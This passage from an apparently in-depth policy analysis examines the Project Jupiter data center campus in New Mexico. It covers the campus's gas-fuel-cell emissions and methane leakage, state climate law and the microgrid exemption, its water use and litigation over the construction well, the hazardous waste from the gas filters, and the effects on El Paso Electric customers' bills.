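After subtracting the carbon dioxide that the leaked methane would otherwise have formed, the leak would raise greenhouse gas emissions by about 1.45 million tons, or 16% of the draft permit's total. A leak that large would also exceed the permit's limit on volatile organic compounds.

More methane escapes from wells, processing plants and pipelines before the gas reaches Santa Teresa, and these emissions are not included in the permit. The amount depends on where the gas comes from. Estimates for the whole US supply chain have ranged from about 1% to a little over 2% of production. An aerial survey of the New Mexico side of the Permian Basin between 2018 and 2020 found that more than 9% of production escaped.

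| Share lost before delivery | Added CO2e per year, over 100 years | Added CO2e per year, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 million tons | 2.4 million tons |
| 2.3% | 1.9 million tons | 5.6 million tons |
| 9.4% | 8.4 million tons | 24.5 million tons |

These figures assume the maximum permitted gas use. The last column is higher because methane traps most of its heat in the first two decades. The bottom row probably attributes too much methane to this plant, because much Permian gas comes up with oil, so oil producers share responsibility for the leaks, and New Mexico has tightened its rules since the survey. Public News Service (2025) quoted Goldstein, a defender of federal methane limits, as saying that producers in the state were already meeting the levels the federal rule would require elsewhere. If 1% to 2.3% of the gas is lost, upstream methane would add roughly 9% to 22% to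 the draft permit's total. The engines that compress and process the gas would also add some carbon dioxide.

Earthworks is therefore right that fuel cells don't make the gas supply any cleaner per cubic foot. But they need less gas than the turbines to generate the same electricity, so they would also cause less leakage upstream.

### Beside the state's emissions and its cities

New Mexico emitted about 114 million metric tons of greenhouse gases in 2018, according to the state's inventory, and more than half came from the oil and gas industry. The draft permit would allow the campus to emit up to 8.0 million metric tons, about 7% of that total. In 2019 Governor Lujan Grisham set a goal of cutting the state's emissions to 45% below their 2005 level by 2030, and the campus would add emissions in the years when the state has to cut them fastest.

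Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje (2026), in *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans*, found that neither New Mexico's December 2025 plan nor the one El Paso adopted a few months later accounted for three new data centers: Project Jupiter, one Meta is building in El Paso, and a larger one planned for the Fort Bliss Army post. Each would have its own power plant. Dave DuBois, the state climatologist, said they would "undo a lot of the very expensive and very meaningful work" on climate (quoted in The Gilmer Mirror's copy of the article). Regulators have mostly considered the three projects separately because they are in two states and no federal law covers their combined emissions.

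Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity told Oil & Gas Watch that 10 million tons was more than Albuquerque, Las Cruces and Santa Fe, "New Mexico's three biggest cities," emit together. Albuquerque and Las Cruces emit 6.7 million metric tons, or about 10 per resident. At the same rate, Santa Fe would add about 0.9 million, for a total of 7.6 million. (Rio Rancho is actually larger than Santa Fe, but replacing one with the other changes the total by only about 0.2 million.)

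The 10.1 million short tons in the first notice equal 9.2 million metric tons, so Cox was right at the time. The 8.0 million in the draft permit is only slightly above the cities' total. The October revision, at about 5.2 million, would put the plant's emissions below the total for Albuquerque and Las Cruces alone.

In the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Microgrid Oversight Act Receives Message From Governor*, state senator Jeff Steinborn equated the project's emissions with those of 2.6 million cars, a figure that referred to the turbines. By the same arithmetic, the draft permit's ceiling equals about 1.6 million cars and the October revision about 1.1 million.

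### Why the permit does not cap greenhouse gases

The draft permit sets binding limits for NOx, carbon monoxide and other pollutants, but the New Mexico Environment Department lists greenhouse gases "for reporting purposes only." This follows from a 2014 US Supreme Court ruling that greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major source under federal law. A plant has to use the best available controls for greenhouse gases only if it is already a major source because of another pollutant.

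The 250-ton threshold for ordinary pollutants therefore also determines whether regulators review millions of tons of carbon dioxide emissions. Acoma's caps of 245 tons of NOx at each turbine plant would have exempted more than 14 million tons of greenhouse gases from that review. The fuel cells would avoid it because carbon monoxide, the pollutant closest to the threshold, is limited to 161 tons. If stack tests showed much higher carbon monoxide emissions than expected, the plant could also face a greenhouse gas review.

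The cap on gas use would indirectly limit carbon dioxide to between 7.8 and 8.9 million tons a year, depending on the energy content of the gas. The operator would measure gas flow continuously, so the cap would be easier to enforce than many of the other limits. However, it would not limit methane leaks or tighten over time, and the permit would have no expiry date.

### The Energy Transition Act

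New Mexico's Energy Transition Act of 2019 mainly covers utilities, and its requirements tighten over time. It required the large investor-owned utilities to get 40% of the electricity they sell from renewable sources by 2025 and requires 50% by 2030. According to the Arrowhead Center (2025), a business and policy center at New Mexico State University, the share must reach 80% by 2040, and all of the electricity must be zero-carbon by 2045. Rural cooperatives have until 2050.

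These rules were not designed for a private power plant about as large as a utility's whole system. State Senator Michael Padilla, a Democrat from Albuquerque, proposed a law for such plants. The New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Bill 418* (2025) would have let people and companies get electricity from a "qualified microgrid" and created an income tax credit for microgrids.

The bill failed, but near the end of the session Padilla added a shorter version to House Bill 93, a bill to modernize the grid. The final text from the New Mexico Legislature includes rules on how utilities may recover the cost from their customers. Guzmán (2026) reports in *How a law to allow microgrids made way* that no particular microgrid came up during the vote.

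The amendment let large sites such as Project Jupiter generate their own electricity from natural gas without meeting the state's renewable energy requirements, according to the article in The Gilmer Mirror. Critics quoted by the Albuquerque Journal say it also lets the larger utilities buy power from microgrids, including power from gas, outside the Act's benchmarks and deadlines for a time. That exception would matter if Oracle sold its surplus to El Paso Electric.

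### What the sponsor and the critics say about the amendment

Padilla presented the original bill as a climate measure. Padilla told a committee that microgrids would serve "underserved communities" and projects such as subdivisions and data centers, and help the state use clean technology and reduce greenhouse gases. Padilla introduced Jennifer Bradfute, a lobbyist for BorderPlex, as an "energy expert." Bradfute told the committee that the company's development was "focused on solar power generation."

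Representative Kristina Ortez, who co-authored House Bill 93, believed the amendment would help hospitals, schools and fire departments. "I feel really hoodwinked in some ways," Ortez told Guzmán. Padilla had mentioned data centers openly in committee, but the lobbyist emphasized solar power, so legislators had little reason to expect one of the largest gas-fired plants in the state.

Stephen Fischmann, the former utility commissioner, went further, saying in a newspaper column by Polich that the amendment "effectively eviscerates" the Energy Transition Act. He argued that the Act would be "essentially meaningless" once a little more than half of the state's electricity generation was exempt. New Mexico's power plants generate roughly 40 million MWh a year. At full output, Project Jupiter would add 21.6 million MWh, or about 35% of the new total. A second campus of the same size would raise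 the exempt share above half.

The Act would still force utilities to clean up the electricity they sell to homes and existing businesses, and the state would emit more without it, so "meaningless" is too strong. But the Act could no longer ensure that all electricity generation in New Mexico becomes carbon-free.

Supporters see data centers as a possible source of money for clean power. In July 2026, energy leaders told legislators that such projects could help the state modernize its outdated grid and meet its renewable goals (Bowling, 2026, *Data centers could modernize NM's electric grid, energy leaders say*). Some legislators wanted a statewide moratorium instead. The energy leaders' argument is stronger for a data center that buys from a utility and pays for new lines and solar farms than for one that generates its own power from gas.

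In 2026 Senator Steinborn tried to close what he called a "gaping loophole," as quoted in a KRWG opinion piece (2026). His Microgrid Oversight Act would have made microgrids follow the Energy Transition Act, put them under the state's utility commission, and required annual reports on their energy and water use. The Senate passed it 22–20, according to Source New Mexico's *New Mexico Senate passes microgrid bill and more*. Padilla was one of four Democrats who voted no, the Albuquerque Journal reported, and an amendment to exclude three counties failed when the lieutenant governor broke a 20–20 tie. The bill evidently did not become law, because The Gilmer Mirror's article still described the exemption as current in October.

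Oracle says the fuel cells provide a "clearer path" to complying with the Energy Transition Act. If the exemption is temporary, the plant may eventually have to meet the 2045 deadline, which fuel cells running on ordinary natural gas could not do. Oracle would then need clean electricity from elsewhere, a different fuel, or a way to capture the carbon dioxide.

### Oracle's plan for 2 GW of renewable energy

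On September 8, 2026, Oracle (2026) asked energy companies to propose 2 GW of new solar, wind, geothermal or other renewable projects anywhere in New Mexico, for delivery between 2027 and 2031. The request supports the company's promise to match the campus's electricity use with carbon-free energy by 2031. According to PV Tech's *Oracle seeks 2GW of renewables for New Mexico data centre complex*, the matching electricity would come from Oracle-funded projects. EnergyTech's *Oracle's 2-GW Renewable RFP Aims to Offset AI Data Center Emissions* describes the plan as an offset.

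The projects would be far too large for the campus, since two gigawatts of solar panels need at least 10,000 acres and Project Jupiter's area is 789 acres. Wherever the projects were built, their electricity would flow into the public grid, while the fuel cells would keep running on gas. A larger connection to El Paso Electric might let the campus draw some power from the grid, but that power would still come from a mix of many plants.

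In October, county commissioners questioned whether the plan would cut emissions at the site or benefit Doña Ana County (Willis, 2026, *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits*). The plan would not change emissions at the site. Local benefits such as construction jobs and lease payments would depend on whether Oracle chose projects in the county, and its published criteria give those projects no preference.

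The plan also looks too small to fulfill the promise. A solar farm in New Mexico produces about 30% of its maximum possible output over a year, and a wind farm about 40%.

| | Electricity per year | Share of a 1,800 MW campus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW of solar | 5.3 million MWh | 33% |
| 2 GW of wind | 7.0 million MWh | 44% |
| 2 GW of geothermal | about 15.8 million MWh | about 100% |

Geothermal plants run almost all the time, but the United States has only about 4 GW of geothermal capacity, so 2 GW in one state by 2031 is very unlikely. To match an average demand of 1,800 MW, Oracle would need about 6 GW of solar or 4.5 GW of wind. It could fill the gap with later projects or by buying certificates from existing wind and solar farms, but certificates from farms that would operate anyway do little to reduce emissions.

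If 2 GW of new solar or wind displaced power from average gas plants, it would avoid roughly 2.5 to 3.4 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 40% to 53% of the campus's emissions at 1,800 MW. The benefit would be smaller if the new solar farms mostly produced power at midday, when the region already has plenty, or if Oracle took sites and grid connections that utilities need to meet their own targets. Oracle has given no budget, but at recent US construction costs, 2 GW of solar or wind would probably cost between $2 billion and $4 billion.

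The Albuquerque Journal had earlier reported on the developer's "Project Green," a plan to buy and import clean energy. In March, Oracle promised to add "solar power and/or fuel cells" to the microgrid itself by the end of 2029. Oracle can now meet the literal terms of that promise with fuel cells that run on gas.

### Hydrogen, biogas and carbon capture

Oracle sees both carbon capture and a later switch to hydrogen or biogas as options for the plant. Robin writes that the fuel-cell design suits carbon capture better than combustion does. Workers would replace the power modules about every five years, so the operator would have regular chances to change the equipment. Oracle gave no cost or date in either of its statements on the subject.

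The table uses the draft permit's efficiency and round prices typical of recent US markets. It covers only fuel and carbon capture, not the fuel cells.

| Option | Assumed price | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | $3 per million Btu | about $20 |
| Biogas, cleaned for pipelines | $10 to $30 per million Btu | $65 to $210 |
| Clean hydrogen, current price | $5 per kilogram | about $250 |
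| Clean hydrogen, US government target | $1 per kilogram | about $50 |
| Natural gas with carbon capture | $40 to $80 per metric ton captured | $35 to $50 |

Hydrogen is the least practical option. The cells would need about 50 kilograms of it per MWh, and making that much from water takes about 2.65 MWh of electricity. A campus averaging 1,800 MW would need about 42 million MWh a year to make its fuel, slightly more than all of New Mexico's power plants generate now. Sending wind and solar power straight to the computers, and keeping hydrogen for the hours when neither is available, would waste much less energy. The draft permit would also allow "only natural gas," so the permit would have to be changed before the plant could switch to hydrogen.

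Biogas is methane from landfills, sewage and manure. Once cleaned, it can travel in ordinary pipelines, and the plant would need little or no change to use it. The obstacle is supply, because an 1,800 MW campus would use more than 100 trillion Btu of gas a year, which is on the same order as the entire US output of pipeline-quality biogas. Oracle could buy some, but it would compete with other customers for the limited supply.

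Carbon capture has the best technical case. The spent fuel gas from the cells is about 95% carbon dioxide once dried, compared with 3% to 5% in the exhaust of a gas turbine, so the carbon dioxide costs much less to separate. A federal tax credit pays up to $85 for each metric ton stored. If the plant runs at 1,800 MW, capturing 90% of its carbon dioxide could earn about $450 million a year, which might cover the cost.

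Building the system would still be difficult. Each cluster would have to keep its spent fuel gas separate from the much larger flow of spent air, and pipes would have to collect the spent gas from 2,275 places. The developers would also need a pipeline to a storage site, or to the Permian oil fields far to the east, where companies inject carbon dioxide to push out more oil. The current design includes none of this equipment, and the New Mexico Environment Department describes the spent fuel gas as "discharged to the atmosphere." Capture would not reduce the methane that leaks before the gas reaches the plant.

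## Water use and the waste from cleaning the gas

Switching from turbines to fuel cells would cut the campus's water use far more than its carbon emissions. Oracle's promise of "negligible" water use is credible for generating electricity and cooling computers, but it does not cover construction, which has probably already used more water than those two systems would need in 30 years.

| Use | Source | One-time use, gallons | Yearly use, gallons |
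|---|---|---|---|
| Making power | Private well | 960,000 | 167,000 |
| Cooling the computers | Private well | 10 million | up to 1,000 |
| Staff kitchens and restrooms | Public utility | none | 7.3 million |
| Construction | Private well | up to 103 million by August 2026 | ends with construction |

Pitcock (2026) gives the water figures for power and cooling on Oracle's behalf in *Project Jupiter's Water Use*. The figure for staff use is the promised average of 20,000 gallons a day. The figure for construction is all the water the rights holder pumped from a new well, some of which may have irrigated a sod farm.

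### Making power

The cells make water as they run, and the system recycles part of it as steam. At the draft permit's maximum gas use, the reactions would produce about 1.6 billion gallons a year, or 4.3 million gallons a day.

Fuel cell operators typically feed in at least two molecules of steam for each molecule of methane, partly to stop carbon from building up on the anode. At that ratio, the plant would need about 4.3 million gallons of outside water a day if it did not recycle its steam.

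The plant needs water at start-up because a cold fuel cell has no steam to recycle. The 960,000 gallons come to about 120 gallons per Energy Server, enough to supply each one with steam for roughly five hours at full power.

Oracle has slightly changed its account of water use after the first fill. In April, Pitcock (2026) wrote in *Project Jupiter Water Facts* that the cells "require no water during normal operations." By August, the company expected to use 167,000 gallons a year for maintenance. That is 17% of the first fill, and workers would replace a similar share of the power modules, a fifth, each year, so the water may be for restarting equipment.

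Bloom's equipment needs cleaner water than the well provides, so the operator would treat the well water first. Treatment usually leaves a salty residue, and the well would have to supply somewhat more water than the systems hold. Pitcock says that approved facilities will take the residue and that none of it will go back into the aquifer.

In a comment to the New Mexico Environment Department, Khalsa (2026) asked for a count that includes indirect water use. The largest indirect use is probably drilling and fracking for gas. Estimates for shale gas are on the order of one gallon of water per million Btu, or about 140 million gallons a year at the plant's maximum gas use. Most of that water would come from the gas fields, not from the aquifer under Santa Teresa.

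### How much the turbines would have used

The developers never published a water figure for the turbines. In early April 2026, the Santa Fe New Mexican reported that the project would need nearly a million gallons a day, mostly for its two gas plants. The figure came from Nat Chakeres, general counsel of the Office of the State Engineer, which administers water rights in New Mexico. The office later said that one of the project's attorneys had mentioned the figure in an informal conversation and that no documents supported it.

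Oracle neither confirmed nor denied the figure of a million gallons a day, but said the water was essential for "advanced emissions control technology." Some turbines spray water into the flame to cool it, which reduces NOx. A million gallons a day would be about 15 gallons per MWh at full output, or a third of a pound of water per pound of gas. Turbines that control NOx this way often use more, so the figure is plausible.

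If it was right, the fuel cells would save up to 365 million gallons a year and use less than a thousandth as much water as the turbines. But the public had expected low water use since before the county's vote in September 2025, when a fact sheet from Project Jupiter (2025) limited ongoing use to "the domestic needs of employees," about 750 people. The fuel cells would bring the project close to that promise. The saving is relative to the turbines' demand, which became public less than three weeks before Oracle announced the change to fuel cells.

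### Cooling the computers

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer becomes heat. Many data centers remove this heat by evaporating water, which absorbs heat as it turns to vapor. Removing 1 MWh of heat this way takes about 390 gallons, so a campus averaging 1,600 MW would evaporate about 15 million gallons a day.

Oracle plans to use a closed loop instead. Pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips, where it picks up heat, and then through outdoor radiators, where fans blow air across the pipes. The same liquid returns to the chips. Each of the four data center buildings needs about 2.5 million gallons to fill its loop. Filling the four loops and the fuel cells for the first time takes 11 million gallons in total. Fortune (2026) and Michigan Public (2026) reported that figure without making clear that it is a one-time amount.

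The loops hold 10 million gallons and are expected to need at most 1,000 gallons of top-up water a year. Leaks, repairs or corrosion could raise that. If operators had to drain and refill every loop once in 15 years, the combined 15-year water use for power and cooling would rise from Oracle's estimate of 13.5 million gallons to 23.5 million. That averages about 1.6 million gallons a year, or the annual use of 16 households by Oracle's measure of 100,000 gallons each.

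The disadvantage of a closed loop is that it needs more electricity in hot weather. On a dry 100°F afternoon, evaporation can cool water to perhaps 70°F, but a radiator cannot cool its liquid below the air temperature. Many AI chips can be cooled with warm liquid, so fans may be enough for most of the year, but other parts of the servers need cooler air. On the hottest days, refrigeration units called chillers may also be needed.

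Pitcock gives no figure for this extra demand. If, for example, chillers handled a quarter of the heat from a 1,600 MW load and removed four units of heat for each unit of electricity, they would draw 100 MW and add about 41 tons of carbon dioxide an hour to the fuel-cell plant's emissions.

The Border Chronicle's *As AI Data Centers Target the Water-Scarce Borderlands* objects that the project's water figures leave out the water used to generate power for cooling. This objection was strong against the turbines but is much weaker against fuel cells. The article also puts the campus's expected water use at 7.5 million gallons a year after the first fill. That is about 20,000 gallons a day, so the figure probably refers to staff use, not the cooling loops.

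### What the county can enforce

Kitchens and restrooms would use more than 40 times as much water each year as power and cooling combined. The local public utility, the Camino Real Regional Utility Authority, would supply it. The developers' agreement with the county limits this use to an average of 20,000 gallons a day and a peak of 60,000.

The limit covers only potable (drinkable) water. The word "potable" was not in the version the commissioners approved on September 19, 2025, but it appeared in the final agreement, which the commission's chairman had authority to complete after the vote. Commissioners have said they understood the limit to cover all daily operations, and the project's website described it that way for months.

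The difference matters because power and cooling would use non-potable water from the private well. The county agreement does not clearly limit use of that water, although Commissioner Susana Chaparro has asked for a cap. Oracle forecasts ongoing use of 168,000 gallons a year, but the county probably could not enforce that figure.

The main legal limit is the well owner's water right. *US Rep. Stansbury voices concerns about New Mexico water use* (Bowling, 2026) puts the amount available to the developers at 2,400 acre-feet, or about 782 million gallons, a year. That is more than 4,600 times Oracle's forecast, though the sod farm draws on the same right.

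US Representative Melanie Stansbury has asked for an inquiry into the project's long-term water use. KNPR (2026) reported that she compared 2,400 acre-feet of water to the needs of about 30,000 homes. At Bowling's figure of two to three homes per acre-foot, that amount would supply only 4,800 to 7,200 homes. KNPR also wrote that the water could irrigate 3,000 pounds of green chiles, while Bowling's figure is 2,000 to 3,000 acres.

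### The construction well

Santa Teresa Capital, which owns the sod farm, sells the project water for construction. In October 2025, with some of its wells failing, the company asked the state for permission to drill another immediately, warning that delays would hurt a "large-scale industrial project." The state engineer granted an emergency authorization within days. From April to August 20, 2026, the company pumped more than 103 million gallons from the new well, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026). That averages roughly 730,000 gallons a day, not far below the turbines' water demand that had alarmed people.

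The group argues that the state engineer should have notified the public and held a hearing before letting irrigation water go to a construction site. On August 23, the Supreme Court of New Mexico (2026) suspended the authorization while it considered the case. Oracle said it would comply, but told News From The States that the order threatened the sod farm and its 14 workers. Kinsey (2026) reported in *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* that the court restored access to the water a month later. On November 19, the group filed a new suit in a lower court asking for another pause, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico's OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026).

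The state defends the pumping by saying that nobody received a new right to water. *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026), a presentation to legislators, describes the pumping as use of an existing right through a replacement well. State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson told Stansbury that the old well had also supplied construction projects for years. Oracle says the owner's total pumping remains below historical levels.

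Using the water for dust control instead of irrigation could permanently remove more water from the aquifer, even if the amount pumped stays the same. When a farm irrigates grass, some of the water soaks back into the ground, but water that trucks spray on bare soil mostly evaporates. A hearing could examine this difference. By September, more than 30 people or groups had protested the authorization, and the state engineer's office had not yet scheduled a hearing.

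### The aquifer and the Rio Grande

The well draws on the Mesilla Basin aquifer, which is connected to the Rio Grande. Heavy pumping lowers the water table, so more of the river seeps into the ground and less flows on to Texas. Khalsa cites data showing that Elephant Butte, the main reservoir upstream, was 8% full on June 11, 2026.

To settle a long dispute with Texas over the Rio Grande, New Mexico must retire water rights from irrigated farmland under an agreement the US Supreme Court approved in May 2026, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The state must reduce pumping in the Lower Rio Grande Basin by 18,200 acre-feet over 10 years, or 5% to 7% of current use, according to 2nd Life Media Alamogordo's *Supreme Court Approves Rio Grande Water Settlement* (2026).

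| | Acre-feet per year |
|---|---|
| Power and cooling at Project Jupiter, after the first fill | 0.5 |
| Project Jupiter staff | 22 |
| Meta's data center at Los Lunas, New Mexico | 213 |
| Turbine plan, as the state engineer's office described it | about 1,100 |
| Well owner's water right | 2,400 |
| Evaporative cooling for a 1,600 MW campus | about 17,000 |
| Pumping cut under the settlement | 18,200 |

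The finished campus would hardly affect this balance if Oracle's figures are correct. It would use about a tenth as much water as Chakeres reports for Meta's data center. The turbines would have used the equivalent of 6% of the required cut. Evaporative cooling would have needed seven times the well owner's entire water right, so a closed loop was nearly essential at this site.

Oracle (2026) calls the well water unsuitable for drinking or municipal use. Khalsa answers that non-potable water still belongs to the same limited supply. The county's plans support Khalsa's point, because officials want to desalinate brackish groundwater for drinking. The Border Chronicle reported that a county official told commissioners this could provide about 800 years' worth of water.

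Oracle also partners with Arable, which gives farmers field data that helps them irrigate more precisely. Pitcock expects this to save about 21 million gallons a year in the Rio Grande watershed. That is almost three times what the finished campus would use, including water for staff, but it would take about five years of savings to match the 103 million gallons from the new well. The watershed is very large, and savings far from Santa Teresa would do little for the local aquifer.

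### The local utility and the $50 million

The Camino Real utility has about 8,000 accounts in and around Sunland Park and Santa Teresa. It has a record of arsenic contamination and decaying equipment, and critics also fault it for not being open with customers. Arsenic occurs naturally in much of the region's groundwater, and long exposure raises the risk of cancer, so the utility depends on reliable treatment plants.

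The campus would add little to the utility's load. If the average account uses 100,000 gallons a year, the campus's 20,000 gallons a day would be about 1% of current demand, and its 60,000-gallon peak about 3%. The project's $50 million for water and wastewater systems would come to $6,250 per account if this utility received all of it.

Pitcock said the project had paid about 80% of the money by August 11, 2026, and expected to pay the rest that month. Oracle says only that the money is for repairing, upgrading and improving local systems. Local officials will decide how to spend it, and arsenic treatment and old pipes are the obvious candidates. Whether residents get safer water depends on those decisions and on how well the utility runs the new equipment.

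### What the gas filters collect

The plant's main waste would come from the desulfurization skids that clean the gas. Bloom Energy's *Hazardous Materials Business Plan Binder* (2018) says the filter material in the company's earlier servers was 35% to 65% zeolites (minerals full of tiny pores), with copper compounds, manganese dioxide, aluminum oxide and activated carbon. Project Jupiter's larger central skids may use a different mixture.

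The pores trap some sulfur compounds, and the metals bind others chemically. Copper oxide, for example, reacts with hydrogen sulfide, which pipeline gas can contain in small amounts:

CuO + H₂S → CuS + H₂O

The filter material also traps benzene, a cancer-causing chemical that natural gas can contain in trace amounts. Over months of use, a filter can collect enough benzene to make the used material hazardous waste. Federal rules classify waste as hazardous if a standard laboratory test washes out at least 0.5 milligrams of benzene per liter of liquid.

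Filters at other fuel-cell sites have lasted from three months to two years, according to *Hazardous Waste Issues Presented by Fuel Cells*, a 2018 presentation by Bunnell, an engineer at Connecticut's environmental agency. The two years expected at Project Jupiter is the top of that range and longer than the 12 to 18 months given in Bloom's 2018 binder.

Neither Oracle nor YGI has said how many tons of sulfur-removal material the plant would use. If the gas contained the maximum 73 tons of sulfur a year and the material held 5% of its weight in sulfur, the plant would use about 1,500 tons of material a year. Cleaner gas would reduce that amount. A site that produces more than about 1.1 tons of hazardous waste in a month is a "large quantity generator," the most strictly regulated category. Project Jupiter would almost certainly be one if the used material fails the benzene test.

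### The dispute over toxic waste

Opponents told the New Mexico Environment Department that the fuel cells would generate hazardous waste. In its June reply, Oracle denied that the cells make or hold any toxic chemicals when they run. It argued that the filters only remove something already in the gas, and that contractors would handle the used material as the law requires.

Oracle is right about where the sulfur comes from, and the benzene comes from the same source. But its answer, though defensible for the fuel cells alone, is misleading about the plant, which cannot run without filters that concentrate these substances into waste someone has to manage. In its safety sheet, Bloom classifies the unused filter material as harmful if swallowed or inhaled and warns that it may contain traces of benzene.

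Bloom has argued with regulators over this waste before. In June 2015, Delaware agreed that the company's filter canisters were exempt from hazardous-waste rules on the ground that they were part of a manufacturing process. In October 2016, the EPA ruled that the exemption did not cover filters that a company removes and sends elsewhere for emptying, and Delaware withdrew its approval that month. In December, the EPA also refused Bloom's request for a national arrangement that would have lasted until the company could make its filters nonhazardous.

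North Carolina fined Apple more than $40,000 over a Bloom installation, partly for shipping waste without the required tracking documents, according to Bunnell's presentation. New Mexico cited a licensed waste facility for accepting Bloom's filters without those documents. EPA's *Demand for Pre-Agreed Upon Penalties* shows that Bloom had paid further penalties by December 30, 2020, when the agency closed the case. Bloom's fine that year for mishandling hazardous material from Delaware was reportedly $1.37 million.

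These cases mostly concern classification, permits and paperwork, and Bunnell describes no spill or poisoning. They still matter because regulators rely on tracking documents to know where hazardous material goes. An anonymous critic's web page, *Bloom Energy Has a Pattern of Downplaying Toxic Waste*, makes the more serious allegation that Bloom told a Texas contractor, Unicat, in 2013 that the contents could go to any public landfill, and that Unicat then found benzene in them. Unicat sued for fraud and the parties settled confidentially, so no court ruled on the claim.

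Bloom later found a legal way to avoid the hazardous-waste rules. In 2017 Indiana decided that ShoreMet, a recycler in the state, could recover copper from the spent material without treating it as hazardous waste, and the EPA accepted that decision. On that basis, a Bloom representative could write in March 2026 that the canisters "are not hazardous waste." This describes their legal status on the way to ShoreMet, and they may still contain benzene.

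The exemption may not help Project Jupiter, because Oracle promised "disposal" in its June reply and did not mention recycling. If the operator sends the material to a landfill, it must first determine whether the material is hazardous and, if so, use licensed carriers and facilities. The New Mexico Environment Department does not settle whether the material is hazardous in its analysis of the air permit, but tells the operator to meet hazardous-waste requirements, "if any." A laboratory test of used material from a comparable Bloom site would largely answer that question before the plant opens.

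## Electricity bills and the local grid

When Oracle promised "no impact" on residents' electricity rates, the campus was expected to barely use the public grid. In October 2026, the company signed an agreement with the local utility, El Paso Electric (EPE), so the promise now also depends on the terms of the campus's grid connection.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A regulated utility adds up the cost of serving all its customers, including a profit on the money it has invested, and charges rates that recover the total. In simplified form:

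Average rate = (fuel and operating costs + depreciation and taxes + return on investment) ÷ electricity sold

A data center buys a lot of electricity, which spreads the utility's existing costs over more sales and can lower everyone's rates. But if the utility has to build power plants and lines to serve it, costs may rise faster than sales. Other customers then pay part of the difference, unless the data center's own rate covers all the new spending.

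EPE's planned gas plant for a Meta data center in El Paso, for comparison, would have a capacity of 366 MW and cost $551.8 million, according to the City of El Paso's *City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN* (2026). A utility typically has to collect about 12% of a new plant's cost each year at first, which would be about $66 million here. If Meta paid none of this and EPE spread it evenly over the roughly 9 million MWh it sells each year, a household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $5 more each month.

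Such costs can cross the state line because EPE serves both El Paso and southern New Mexico. In February, the City of El Paso (2026) welcomed a decision that New Mexico customers would share the cost of EPE's Newman Unit 6 power plant with Texas customers. Customers in Doña Ana County could therefore help pay for a plant that EPE builds for a data center in Texas.

Data centers can also raise prices by competing for scarce supply. In the grid region that includes Pennsylvania and Virginia, the price of guaranteed generating capacity rose about ninefold in a 2024 auction, and the market's independent monitor attributed much of the increase to data centers. EPE is not part of that market, but it buys some power from other suppliers and pays more when they are short of power.

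### What on-site power prevents

A campus with no grid connection would avoid both problems, because EPE would neither build nor buy anything for it. That protection is valuable because the campus is so large. Celaya Solutions' *Project Jupiter & El Paso Power* reports that EPE could supply about 2,300 MW in 2020, only 127 MW more than its customers' highest demand. EPE has added capacity since then, but a campus averaging 1,600 MW would increase that 2020 peak by nearly three quarters.

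Separation also protects the grid from sudden changes in the computers' demand. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused dozens of data centers to switch to backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand within seconds. A change of that size would be much harder to control on EPE's system, which is many times smaller.

### From no connection to an agreement

Project Jupiter (2025) told residents in a fact sheet that the campus would produce its own electricity on site, "without higher electric bills." The developers said their microgrid would not connect to EPE's grid, according to Deceleration's *Open AI, Oracle to power massive $165B Project Jupiter data center campus*. By July 2026, the plan included the small substation that Robin described.

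Later that month, Oracle executive Mahesh Thiagarajan acknowledged that the company had no immediate contingency plan if the state refused the air permit. He suggested that the project would then try to buy power from EPE, and that work might otherwise have to stop, according to KUNM's *WED* (2026). EPE would probably not turn Oracle away. In a statement to The Texas Tribune about data centers in the region, the utility said its obligation is "to reliably serve every customer who requests service." EPE can still set conditions, and a large customer may have to wait years for new equipment.

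Oracle and El Paso Electric (EPE) signed an energy service agreement in October. Oracle would pay $10 million a year for 10 years and return up to $55 million a year to EPE's customers for three years, according to a brief Chinese-language item in TMTPost, *甲骨文与埃尔帕索电力签署能源协议* ("Oracle and El Paso Electric sign energy agreement"). Together these payments could reach $265 million.

If all of EPE's customers shared the $55 million in proportion to their use, a household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would save about $4 a month. The saving would be much larger if only New Mexico customers shared the money. EPE is seeking another $70 million a year in New Mexico, which would add about $42 a month to the average Doña Ana County home's bill, according to *El Paso Electric proposes $70 million rate increase in Doña Ana County* (Oza, 2026). Oracle's payments could offset almost four fifths of the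 $70 million, but only for three years.

EPE asked for that increase months before it signed the agreement with Oracle, and before there were any data centers on the campus to serve. Residents may well see higher bills while Project Jupiter is under construction, but the timing alone would not mean that the campus caused them.

The effect of the new connection depends on how much power it can carry and when. Construction sites and offices use little power, and utilities commonly require new customers to pay for their own connections. Backup service can be expensive even when it supplies little energy. If the campus needed 100 MW of backup for a few hours a year, EPE would have to keep 100 MW of generating capacity and lines available all year. Utilities can recover that cost with a standby rate, which charges for reserved capacity even when the customer does not use it. If Oracle paid only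 for the electricity it used, other customers would pay for most of the reserve.

### What the state regulator can control

The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission (PRC) regulates El Paso Electric (EPE), which has more than 100,000 customers in the state (El Paso Electric, 2026). The PRC approves EPE's rates and decides which expenses customers must cover. In one recent case, it let EPE charge customers in southern New Mexico about $5.7 million for nuclear power used during a severe winter storm in 2021. Las Cruces challenged the decision, but the state Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in May (New Mexico Administrative Office of the Courts, *Supreme Court resolves dispute over a utility’s purchase of power*, 2026).

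The PRC has no comparable authority over Project Jupiter's plant, which would serve a private customer under the state's microgrid law. It cannot set the price Oracle pays for the fuel cells' electricity, decide whether the plant is a sensible investment, or make the owner keep power in reserve for residents. Its influence is limited to the campus's dealings with EPE, where it can examine any special rate for Oracle, refuse to let EPE charge other customers for equipment that only Oracle needs, and require Oracle to provide financial guarantees as a condition of service.

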